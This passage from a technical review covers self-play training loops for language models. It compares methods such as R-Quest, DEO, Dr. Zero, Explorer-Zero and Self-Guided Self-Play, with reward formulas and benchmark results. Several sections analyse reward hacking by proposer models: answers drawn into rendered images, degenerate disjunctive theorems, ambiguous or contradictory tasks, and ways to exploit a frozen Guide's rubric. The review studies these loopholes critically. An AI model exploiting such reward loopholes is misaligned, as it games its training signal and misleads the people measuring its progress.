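R-Quest, Li and colleagues' fix, keeps R-Zero's structure and adds a validity check and a novelty check. R-Few, a follow-up from the R-Zero group, instead gives the proposer a small set of human examples.

The validity check depends on training before the loop starts. The solver trains on 1,943 questions from an earlier R-Zero run, 802 valid and 1,141 invalid, with GPT-5.6-Sol's verdicts and answers as the reference. It gets a reward of 1 for correctly answering a valid question or answering "INVALID" to an invalid one, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for any other answer. The penalty is meant to stop it from rejecting every question that looks difficult.

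Inside the loop, the solver looks at each new question nine times under instructions to solve it or reject it. Let u be the share of these attempts that reject it. If more than half do, the proposer's reward is ½ − u, which is negative. Otherwise the solver makes ten fresh attempts under ordinary instructions, and the reward is

$$r = g \cdot \min(s,\, 1-s)$$

where s is the share of attempts that agree with the majority answer, and g is 1 if the question passes the novelty check and 0 if it doesn't.

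For the question about multiples of 5, the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver notices the problem. If the solver rejects the question in six of its nine attempts, the proposer gets −0.17. If it rejects the question in only four, the question goes on to the second stage and the proposer can get 0.5, the maximum under this formula.

The novelty check uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare each question with eight others drawn at random from the batch. The question fails if any of the eight is of the same type. If a share p of the batch is of that type, the chance of passing is about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. A type that spreads through the batch therefore loses most of its reward, even if the questions are worded differently. A stricter version with 16 comparisons reduced repetition further but gave lower maths scores, perhaps because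 it also blocked harder variants of familiar questions.

On Qwen3-4B, R-Quest reached 51.64 within five rounds. Over ten rounds, it stayed above R-Zero's best score and peaked at 51.92 in the last round. The share of valid questions rose from 88.0% in round one to between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four onwards. At the end, the solver's majority answers to valid questions were still 54.69% accurate.

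Li and colleagues also removed each check in turn. The best score within five rounds was 51.02 without the novelty check and 50.27 without the validity check, so neither check matters much over a short run. Over ten rounds, the model trained without the validity check collapsed late in training, while the model trained without the novelty check declined slightly but stayed above the base model.

The solver became a stricter judge of questions. On 297 held-out questions, it rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones by round ten, while R-Zero's solver never rejected more than about 26%. Li and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid questions accepted and the share of invalid ones rejected, rose from 64.80% to 72.93%. The round-ten figures imply that the solver accepted only 59.5% of the valid questions and wrongly rejected the other two in five, many of which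 were probably hard. This may steer the proposer towards obviously valid questions, and a rising share of valid questions would not reveal it.

The larger limit is that R-Quest depends on an outside model. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the data that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions. The loop itself makes no further calls to a stronger model, as Li and colleagues point out, but examples from that data make up 10% of the solver's training in every round. When the researchers froze the judge of validity at its starting state, the maths score fell to 49.93, no better than with no validity check.

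GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the share of valid questions, grouped them by type and verified the reference answers, so R-Quest's solver learned from the same model that later assessed its questions. The benchmark scores do not have this problem, which makes them the stronger evidence. But they come from one run per setting, as far as the reported results show, and the best round for every method was chosen using the benchmarks themselves.

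### Rewards for novelty alone

Two methods from earlier in 2026 treated the decline as a problem of repetition. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the failure "Diversity Illusion" and divides it into two forms. In the first, the proposer can return to old question types in later rounds, because R-Zero enforces diversity only within a batch. In the second, questions look different but require nearly the same reasoning. R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare questions by the skills they need, it has a separate code model write a program that solves each one, then measures how similar the programs are.

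*OCNR*, also presented at ICML 2026, trains a small detector to recognise questions like those the solver has already seen. The proposer earns a bonus for questions that the detector scores as unfamiliar. The detector uses the solver's internal representations of the questions rather than their wording, so rephrasing a familiar question should earn little.

Li and colleagues reimplemented both methods from their published descriptions and ran them alongside R-Zero and R-Quest. The scores are averages over the seven maths benchmarks, from the best of five rounds.

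| Method | Main change to R-Zero | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | – | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | bonus for unfamiliar questions | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | penalty for similar solutions, past and present | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | validity and novelty checks | 51.64 | 30.69 |

R-Diverse improves on R-Zero by less than a point on both models. OCNR gains about half a point on Qwen3-4B and scores slightly below R-Zero on OctoThinker-3B. This comparison comes from the paper on a competing method, and a reimplementation can miss details that matter, so the gap to R-Quest may be smaller than it looks. *R-Diverse* reports that, in its own tests, its gains last for more rounds than those of earlier self-play methods.

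Still, the ten-round results for R-Quest suggest that novelty alone would not be enough, since the version with only the novelty check collapsed. Novelty rewards could also favour invalid questions. A question with contradictory conditions is likely to be unlike anything the solver has seen, so it could earn a larger novelty bonus than a well-formed question of a known type. Neither method includes a check that would prevent this.

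### Choosing questions without training a proposer

Much of the trouble above starts with rewards that change the proposer's weights. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, removed that step. Their method, DEO, starts from the same closed-form result as DPO. If a proposer maximises a reward r(x) under a KL penalty of weight β, its ideal distribution over questions is

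$$q(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the distribution of questions that the untrained model writes. Training a proposer is one way to approach q. Another is to keep the model frozen and select among its questions.

In each round, the frozen model writes 2,000 questions and then proposes a rewritten version of each. The solver attempts the new version, which gets a score for agreement near one half, with a penalty for overlapping wording. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it still replaces it with probability

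$$e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta}$$

so the search can leave a dead end. This repeats up to five times per question. In one example, a modular arithmetic question became a question about the smallest exponent with a certain property, and its score rose from 0 to 0.89.

Deng and colleagues compared four conditions after three rounds on the seven maths benchmarks.

| Condition | OctoThinker-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
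|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.4 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Frozen proposer, no selection | 27.5 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| R-Zero | 25.9 | 45.9 | 52.9 |
| DEO | 28.3 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

DEO matched or beat R-Zero and took 52% to 61% less time on the same hardware. The frozen proposer without selection also came close to R-Zero on Qwen3-4B, even though R-Zero had larger pools of questions in the Qwen runs, and beat it on OctoThinker-3B. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, training the proposer added almost five points on Qwen3-4B. The two results are hard to reconcile, and Deng and colleagues' result fits better with the small effect of proposer training in Absolute Zero.

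DEO does not solve the problem of invalid questions. A rewrite that makes a clear question ambiguous would usually raise the question's score, and the selection rule would then always accept the rewrite. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that high uncertainty can come from ill-posed questions as well as hard ones, but they did not measure validity. Selection raised the share of questions in the target band of agreement from 50.7% to 69.0%, and some of that increase could come from ambiguous questions.

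Freezing the proposer limits how far errors spread, because the same unchanged model writes new questions each round and cannot learn to write worse ones. The solver still learns from its own votes, and as it drifts, the rule selects different questions. Three rounds are too few to show whether freezing the proposer avoids a late decline, since R-Zero was also still improving on Qwen3-4B after three rounds.

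Removing proposer training also allows a closed model to write the questions. Qwen3-4B reached 49.6 when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them and the solver still supplied the labels. Some of that gain comes from outside the loop, as with R-Quest's starting data.

### A loop that was still improving after five rounds

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended the R-Zero recipe to models that answer questions about images. It added a third role, the coder, so that the loop could make its own pictures. All three roles start as copies of one model and train in turn. In the longest run, the score was still rising when training stopped.

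The proposer writes a description of an image, an easy question with an intended answer, and a hard question with no intended answer. The coder turns the description into drawing code, and a program renders the image. If the solver's answer to the easy question matches the intended one, the image probably shows what the description says. The hard question gets a majority-vote label, as in R-Zero.

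For each image that renders, the proposer earns

$$\min(R_{\text{easy}},\, 0.5) + \min(c,\, 1-c)$$

where R_easy is the share of attempts that got the easy question right and c is the share that agree on the hard one. Further terms penalise batches dominated by one kind of image or by similar wording. The data gate requires more than half of the attempts at the easy question to be right and agreement on the hard question to fall between 27% and 75%.

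For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 50.7% to 53.0%, 53.1%, 54.1%, 54.2% and 54.5% over five rounds. (The paper's text gives 56.6% for the last round, but the individual scores average 54.5%.) More than half of the gain came in the first round, and rounds four and five added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The 4-billion-parameter version peaked at 53.5% in round one and scored 53.4% in round three, so only the larger model's results support the claim of continuing improvement.

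Removing parts of the reward lowered performance. Without the cap of 0.5 on the easy question, the coder increasingly wrote the answers into the image as text, and the solver stopped improving at 52.3%. This is clearly reward exploitation, since a solver that reads the answer off the image scores well on the easy question however badly the image matches the description. Without the penalty for too many images of one kind, the proposer converged on types that render easily, such as histograms, and accuracy rose to 51.7% and then fell to 49.4%, below where it began. Li, Du and colleagues identified both patterns from only ten examples per round, but the benchmark scores are consistent with them.

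The full system may have lasted longer because the renderer and the easy question filter out many faulty tasks before they reach the solver. Neither checks the hard question, which can still have two readings. Model size may also have helped, since the larger models in R-Zero started to decline later and the only five-round run in *MM-Zero* used an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. Nobody has run R-Zero's ten-round test on this system or counted how many of its hard questions are invalid.

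## Tying self-play to documents, human examples and formal proof

Every question and label in R-Zero comes from the two models in training, so nothing corrects a mistake that both of them make. Since October 2025, several groups have added outside material or checks to this kind of loop, using questions written by people, documents to ask about, simulated environments or a program that checks proofs. Each addition prevents some, but not all, of the ways a proposer can earn reward without helping the solver.

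### Human questions as examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which adds a small pool of labelled human questions to R-Zero's loop. The pool holds about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five questions picked at random from the pool. The solver trains on questions from both the proposer and the pool, but only those it gets right on 30% to 70% of its attempts. Correct answers to the human questions earn extra reward.

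The proposer still generates the synthetic questions, and majority vote still labels them. The proposer's printed reward formula is also the same as in R-Zero. Yu and colleagues describe a term for similarity to the human questions, but the formula does not contain it. The examples therefore influence the proposer only through its prompt.

This seems to be enough to stop one kind of drift. When Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero, their score for the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions became much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. Under R-Few, variety and length both stayed steady while the questions grew harder. Yu and colleagues did not measure how many questions were valid, so it is unknown whether the examples also reduced the ambiguous and contradictory questions that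 *Questioning the Questions* found.

R-Few also scored higher than R-Zero on benchmarks, by 3.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5% of the data. But its solver learned directly from thousands of questions with reliable answers, and none of the reported runs trained a solver on those questions alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary supervised learning rather than from a better proposer.

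### Documents and a search engine

SPICE, a system from October 2025, bases each question on a document from a large collection. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the reference answer comes from the document itself, which removes the vote. The proposer's reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}]\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

where v is the variance of the sampled answers. If each answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, v equals p(1 − p) for a solve rate p. The reward is then 1 at a solve rate of one half, 0.82 at a quarter and 0.28 at a tenth, and it falls to 0.04 when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

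A proposer can still write an ambiguous question about a clear document, and the solver then loses reward for a defensible interpretation. But the reference answer does not depend on the solver's current answers, so it cannot get worse from round to round the way R-Zero's labels did.

Yu and colleagues compared the systems on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | Outside information | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
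|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both kinds of outside information helped, but it is uncertain which helped more. The SPICE scores come from its developers' report, while Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero and R-Few themselves. Reruns of the same system also often differ by a point or two.

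*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, January 2026) trains models that answer questions by searching. It keeps fixed a copy of Wikipedia, a search engine and the mix of question types. The proposer receives a document and the number of facts (hops) that the solver must chain together. It searches for connected facts, then writes a question and its answer. The solver gets the question without the document, and earns reward for matching the proposer's answer exactly.

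If k of the solver's n attempts match, the proposer earns

$$r = \frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{for } 0<k<n, \qquad r = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for correct format. Apart from a constant factor, this is Absolute Zero's reward. With five attempts, its expected value peaks at a solve rate of about 0.33.

In Dr. Zero, however, the proposer writes the answers after reading search results, and no program computes them. One printed example starts from a passage that says the businessman Robert Holmes à Court studied at the University of Auckland and Massey University, "where he graduated" in 1962. The proposer asked where he graduated and gave Massey as the answer. That is the natural reading, but nothing in the loop checked it.

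The proposer can even get the maximum reward for a wrong answer key. Suppose it misreads a page, and the solver answers correctly in four of five attempts but repeats the proposer's mistake in the fifth. Then k = 1, so the proposer gets that reward and the solver's next update favours the mistake. Giving no reward when k = 0 removes only the errors that the solver does not repeat in any attempt. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that wrong and ambiguous answers remain but do not estimate how many.

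Even so, the system did nearly as well as a search agent trained on human-labelled questions. Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 32.6%, against 32.7% for the supervised agent and 25.6% for R-Zero with the same search tool. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.2%, against 38.4% for the supervised agent.

The starting document mattered more than the shape of the reward. After one round, the smaller model averaged 30.4%, compared with 24.5% without the document and 29.5% when the reward was changed to peak at a 50% solve rate. The document probably supplies variety that a model does not produce on its own. When Yue and colleagues had another model classify 500 questions from R-Zero with search, it labeled 95.6% as needing only one hop.

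The smaller model improved for three rounds, but by less each time, and the larger one fell from 37.2% in the second round to 36.0% in the third. Further rounds brought little or no gain. The plateau remained despite an outside source of facts, although Yue and colleagues attribute part of the larger model's trouble to a technical fault in how training handled text across several search steps.

### Environments where the proposer's actions become the checks

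When an agent operates software, there is no answer to compare its work against, so someone has to decide what counts as finishing the job. A proposer that writes the checking program could write one that passes almost anything. Self-Challenging Agents, an earlier system with a frozen proposer, guards against this by having the proposer supply a working solution and some failing examples with each checking program.

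*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the checking program with a saved state of the environment. The proposer acts in the environment first, for up to 30 or 40 turns. It explores, declares a task, carries it out and submits a description. The loop then saves the environment's state, and a solver that starts from the same initial state succeeds if it ends in a state that matches the saved one. The proposer can also mark subtasks along the way, each with its own saved state, and a solver that fails the task earns a reward equal to the share of subtasks it reached.

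The proposer controls the description, the actions and the choice of subtasks, but the environment, the starting state and the rule for comparing states are fixed from outside. The proposer cannot set an impossible goal, because it has just reached the goal itself. Rules then reject proposals that have no final description, repeat subtasks, or have a description that names an app or object absent from the proposer's actions.

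These rules leave gaps. The proposer's reward is

$$r = 1 - |2\hat p - 1| + 0.3K + 0.3A$$

where p̂ is the solve rate, K the number of distinct subtasks and A the number of kinds of action used. Three subtasks and four kinds of action earn 2.1, more than twice the maximum for difficulty, even if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Two subtasks count as repeats only if they leave the same state and their descriptions also share most of their words.

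In an example from Liu and colleagues, set in a simulated Spotify account, the proposer marked three subtasks: logging in, surveying the user's songs and creating a playlist. It then added four songs and submitted a task that named the playlist and all four songs. The prompt asks the proposer not to mark logins, but the filter accepted this example. The third subtask was also saved while the playlist was empty, so under the published formula a solver that repeated the three steps and added no songs would earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that failed attempts can tie with successful ones in this way.

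Vague descriptions can also earn the proposer reward. If it gives a to-do item medium priority but leaves this out of the description, any solver attempt that picks another priority fails. If about half of the attempts guess correctly, the proposer earns the maximum difficulty reward. R-Zero has the same problem with ambiguous questions, although here the reference at least stays fixed.

Liu and colleagues checked for padding. Proposers with a subtask reward took about as many steps as those without one, made fewer calls to the apps, and directed a larger share of their steps at the final task. However, the tasks narrowed somewhat over training, with the share that involved more than one app falling from 27% to 18%.

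The benchmarks have their own tests, which the proposer cannot influence, and results on them are good. On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, training raised the share of tasks a 30-billion-parameter model completed from 25.2% to 59.7%, compared with 62.7% for training on human-written tasks. A version that wrote tasks without acting first, and took the solver's most common final state as the reference, reached 29.5%. Acting first raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. The subtask reward probably helps because, at a solve rate of 1%, all 16 attempts at a task fail 85% of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

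### Formally verified Rust

Formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee than unit tests. A unit test checks a program on a few inputs, so a prime-checking function that returns "true" only for 3 will pass if 3 is the only input tested. A formal verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. The specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output.

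In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) built a training loop that generates its own problems and checks solutions with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The loop starts from 274 existing problems. In each round, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model makes ten attempts at every specification, and the loop fine-tunes the original model afresh on one program per specification that Verus accepted. The proposer then receives twelve specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to their solve rates, and writes new ones at each level. The proposer's weights never change and it earns no reward, so training does not push it to exploit anything.

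The trained model solved 25.3% of the problems in MBPP, a held-out set, on a single attempt, compared with 11.0% after training on the starting problems alone. On HumanEval, another held-out set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. When the loop trained on every program without checking it, the scores fell to 11.3% on MBPP, barely above the result from the starting problems alone, and to 7.8% on HumanEval, which was below it. These are averages over five runs, so the case for verification is solid.

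Wilf and colleagues conclude that formal verification provides a "non-exploitable" training signal. This is close to true for the solver. Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, but barring bugs in the verifier, it does not accept a program that breaks its specification. As they note in their appendix, the guarantee is relative to the specification, and here a language model writes the specification.

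A specification can be valid Rust and still require almost nothing. If it requires only that a sorting function return numbers in order, a program that overwrites every number with zero satisfies it. If its conditions on the input contradict each other, any program satisfies it, because no input meets those conditions. Before the solver starts, the loop checks each specification by attaching it to a dummy program that Verus accepts without verifying. This removes specifications that do not compile, about half of the unique ones. Wilf and colleagues say that the check also tests logical consistency, but it should not reveal contradictions, because Verus does not verify the dummy program.

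They do not report how many of the accepted specifications were weak, but one of their scaling experiments suggests that some tasks were more useful than others. Raising the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed about the same (14.4%, then 14.3%), even though all of the extra training programs were correct.

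### Theorems that are provable and teach nothing

A proof checker, like a Python interpreter, can confirm that an answer is correct but not that the task was worth solving. Absolute Zero's reward allowed guessing games, but nobody had shown a proposer settling on them. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a self-play loop with a proof checker for long enough to see something very similar happen.

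The experiment used Lean, a language in which a program can check mathematical proofs, and started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The aim was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. In each round, the solver attempts every problem eight times. For each problem the solver has never solved, the proposer, called the Conjecturer, writes a simpler related theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. Correct proofs become training data.

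The Conjecturer's basic reward for a new theorem is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. This favours theorems that the solver proves only occasionally.

After the Conjecturer had trained on this reward alone for about four million attempted proofs, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver proved many of these theorems, and Lean accepted every proof that the solver trained on, but the theorems did not help with the target problems.

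A likely reason such theorems earned high rewards is that "or" makes it easier to write a true statement but harder to find its proof, though Bailey and colleagues do not analyse this. Take the claim that, for every whole number n, either n is prime, or n is greater than 100, or n² + n is even. The last clause is always true, so the theorem is provable, but a solver that tries to prove either of the first two fails. If it picks a clause at random, it succeeds a third of the time and the Conjecturer receives a reward of about 0.67 per theorem. Adding more false clauses lowers the solve rate further and needs no mathematical insight.

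A Conjecturer could also exploit its reward by writing theorems with contradictory premises, the flaw that left many of R-Zero's questions without a right answer. In Lean, anything follows from a contradiction, so these theorems are true and provable, and they can be fairly hard if the contradiction takes work to find. Bailey and colleagues did not report whether their Conjecturer wrote any.

### The Guide

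Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide. This is a copy of the starting model that stays frozen during training and rates each new theorem against the unsolved problem that prompted it. The rating has three parts: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The score is

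$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

and drops to zero if complexity is 3 or 4, which covers conclusions that join several unrelated clauses with "or". The Conjecturer's reward is this score times the basic reward.

With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions and their length stayed near those of the original problems. For one unsolved problem about the sides of a triangle, the Conjecturer late in training proposed a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural step in a proof by cases. Without the Guide, the same problem led to a convoluted set of alternatives.

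To compare methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once after C attempted proofs:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting share, A is the level the curve approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the midpoint, and B sets how quickly the curve approaches A.

| Method | How it compares |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the 3,323 problems only | baseline |
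| Conjecturer does not see the unsolved problems, no Guide | no better than the baseline |
| Frozen Conjecturer, no Guide | better than the baseline |
| Trained Conjecturer, no Guide | better still, fitted limit 65.5% |
| Full SGS | best, fitted limit 67.1% |

The full system's fitted limit was 7% higher than the baseline's, and SGS passed the baseline's limit in under 80 rounds. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems the baseline never solved, though it had about twice as many attempts.

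After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover solved with four attempts per problem. The result shows how far a small model can go with enough training, but the small model made over 470 times as many attempts as the larger one, which made about 13,000 across the 3,323 problems. The small model also trained on the test problems themselves, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt at any point had succeeded.

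The Guide accounts for a fairly small part of this. It raised the fitted limit by 1.6 points, but refitting the curve without the last 30% of the data moved the SGS estimate by about as much. The Guide run was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the Guide helped. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved problem did more, since the version without that did no better than plain reinforcement learning. Even the Conjecturer that drifted to degenerate theorems beat the frozen one, whose theorems soon became too easy.

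The solver's training method also mattered. Under CISPO, a method related to GRPO, the solver's outputs quickly lost variety. It then proved a given theorem on every attempt or on none, which left the Conjecturer with no reward, and the system did no better than CISPO without new theorems.

### Whether the Conjecturer can exploit the Guide

The Guide scores theorems written by the Conjecturer, another copy of the same language model, which could learn to write theorems that the Guide overrates. Freezing the Guide keeps its scoring from changing, but the policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments overoptimized against proxy reward models that were also frozen.

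The scoring formula contains one opening. A tidy theorem that has nothing to do with the target gets a relevance of 1 and full marks for form, for a score of 4. A tidy and directly useful one scores 7. The basic reward then multiplies each score:

| Theorem | Guide's score | Solve rate | Reward before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, directly useful | 7 | 5 in 8 | 2.6 |
| Tidy, unrelated to the target | 4 | 1 in 8 | 3.5 |

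The unrelated theorem earns more because it is harder, so a Conjecturer could score well by ignoring the target. The experiment without the unsolved problems suggests that such theorems are worth very little.

Multiplying the two rewards blocks some simpler tricks. A theorem that nearly restates the target would look highly relevant, but the solver has never solved the target and would probably fail, so the reward would be zero. A trivial special case would fall among the easiest 30%. To exploit both rewards, a theorem has to look clean and relevant but be hard for a reason that does not help with the target. A theorem with hidden contradictory premises might do this, and the rubric has no item that checks for them.

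The 200 rounds that Bailey and colleagues ran show no sign of this. The average Guide score started high and stayed high, so by the Guide's judgement the Conjecturer did not drift towards unrelated theorems. The number of target problems solved, which Lean checks and the Guide cannot affect, kept rising. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it also trained on more of the theorems written for that target. The low share of "or" conclusions is weaker evidence, because the rubric explicitly penalises them.

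Most of the outside information also enters through that rubric. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the resulting theorems, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The Guide therefore applies human judgments about failures people had already seen, and a person would have to notice any new kind of degenerate theorem.

They expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because the theorems that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on which theorems were soon followed by a proof of their target. A target proof that passes Lean's check would then count as evidence that the theorem was useful, though the solver may have been about to prove the target anyway.

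## Whether filtering tasks or fixing rewards prevents collapse (2026)

Bailey and colleagues' Guide changed the proposer's reward in a loop where Lean already checked every proof. Absolute Zero also rewarded the proposer and checked that each program ran. Because loops usually have both protections, it is hard to tell which one prevents collapse. In *Survive or Collapse* (May 2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues separated them by switching the data gate on and off under several rewards. They concluded that a strict gate is enough to keep the loop stable under any reward, and that no reward can do this without the gate.

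### Seven runs with the gate on or off

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, in which one model both proposes tasks and solves them. To solve a task, the model predicts the output of a Python function for a given input. A gate admits a task to the training pool only if the program runs without error and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, every proposal in a readable format enters the pool.

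The proposer and the solver could each have a grounded reward, which depends on the Python interpreter, or an ungrounded one, which doesn't. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output, while an ungrounded solver earns a self-consistency reward over 16 attempts. The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate over eight fresh attempts. An attempt counts as solved if it matches the interpreter's output when the proposer is grounded, or the proposer's claimed answer when it is ungrounded.

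They repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, ADD(x, MAX(y, 3)) gives 7 when x = 2 and y = 5. Every expression that runs has exactly one output, a whole number, and the model did not see the language in pretraining.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
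| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| grounded | grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| grounded | self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| ungrounded | self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| grounded | grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| ungrounded | grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| grounded | self-consistency | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| ungrounded | self-consistency | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, models scored 0.67 with the gate and almost zero without it, while replacing the self-consistency reward with the interpreter's answers added only 0.04. The gated models also improved at two tasks outside the training loop, predicting inputs and writing code from a description, while the ungated models collapsed on both.

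### Two routes to collapse

With a self-consistency reward and no gate, the solver learns to give consistent but wrong answers. Pu and colleagues found that the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that nearly all 16 attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. Further training could not undo the damage, as when Shafayat and colleagues' model answered 1 to everything. Self-consistency solvers also collapsed in the small language, so the quirks of Python can't be the cause.

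Grounded solvers failed in Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on the order of items in a set, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. No solver can reliably predict such outputs, so the grounded reward stopped being informative. In the small language, where such programs are impossible, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

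That explanation seems incomplete. An uninformative reward should leave a model roughly unchanged, but these models fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. The proposer's updates may have caused some of the drop, since the proposer and solver share weights. The proposer's reward, as printed, is also highest for a task that nobody solves, whereas Absolute Zero gives such a task no reward. If the solver fails every attempt, only the proposer's updates still change the model. The experiment does not isolate this effect, and the same reward did not cause such a drop in the small language.

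### A proposer that checks its answers

With a self-consistency solver and no gate, the loop collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge most quickly, whether or not the answer is right.

This fits poorly with another of their claims, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The reward suggests another explanation. Suppose six of the solver's eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and two are right. The solve rate is 0.25, and the grounded proposer earns 0.75. If the six had agreed on the right answer and the other two were wrong, it would earn 0.25. A grounded proposer therefore earns most for tasks on which the solver's majority is wrong, and a self-consistency reward trains the solver in the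 wrong direction on those tasks. This incentive can't cause a collapse alone, because the gated run with the same two rewards reached 0.67.

The evidence for the paradox is also weak. It comes only from the speed of one pair of Python runs, both of which ended near zero. In the small language, the grounded proposer's run ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### How much leakage the loop tolerates

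Pu and colleagues then replaced the on-off gate with a leak rate ε. Programs that pass the execution check always enter, and each failing program enters with probability ε. They tested seven values of ε in Python, with neither role grounded.

At ε = 0.05, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but validation accuracy on output prediction barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). This accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. A broader validation score, which also covers easier and less closely related problems, did not show the collapse. It was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and dropped below that value only at ε = 0.70.

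The leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a share v of the proposals fails the check, the share of bad tasks among those that enter is

$$\frac{\varepsilon v}{\varepsilon v + (1-v)}$$

If the filter accepts every valid task and 5% of broken ones (ε = 0.05), broken tasks make up about 5% of the pool when half of the proposals are broken, and 31% when nine in ten are. So if the proposer drifts towards broken programs, the share of broken tasks in the pool rises even though ε stays the same. This may be why the loop keeps working despite some leakage, then fails abruptly beyond a certain point.

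The exact thresholds are uncertain because results probably vary a lot between runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In a separate test, Pu and colleagues trained with the strict gate for 150 steps and then let 5% of the failing programs through. By step 450, accuracy had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strictly gated run. They take this as evidence that loosening the gate does not help even after the model has stabilized. But the model trained with a 5% leak from the beginning finished at 0.668, and a leak that starts later is unlikely to do more harm than one present throughout.

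### The ceiling under a strict gate

With a strict gate, the loop stayed stable but eventually stopped improving. Late in training at ε = 0, only about 0.7% of the 128 proposals generated per step entered the pool, or roughly one new task per step. In the run with both rewards grounded, accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, then more slowly while the solver reused old tasks, and stopped rising after about step 440.

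Letting more programs through did not help, because the share of proposals that entered stayed flat up to ε = 0.20 and rose only in runs that had collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the limit to a requirement that tasks suit the solver's current ability. Their formal description of the gate includes only the execution check, but this explanation implies that the gated runs probably had a difficulty filter as well. They suggest raising the limit with a better curriculum or occasional tasks from outside the loop.

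### How far the result reaches

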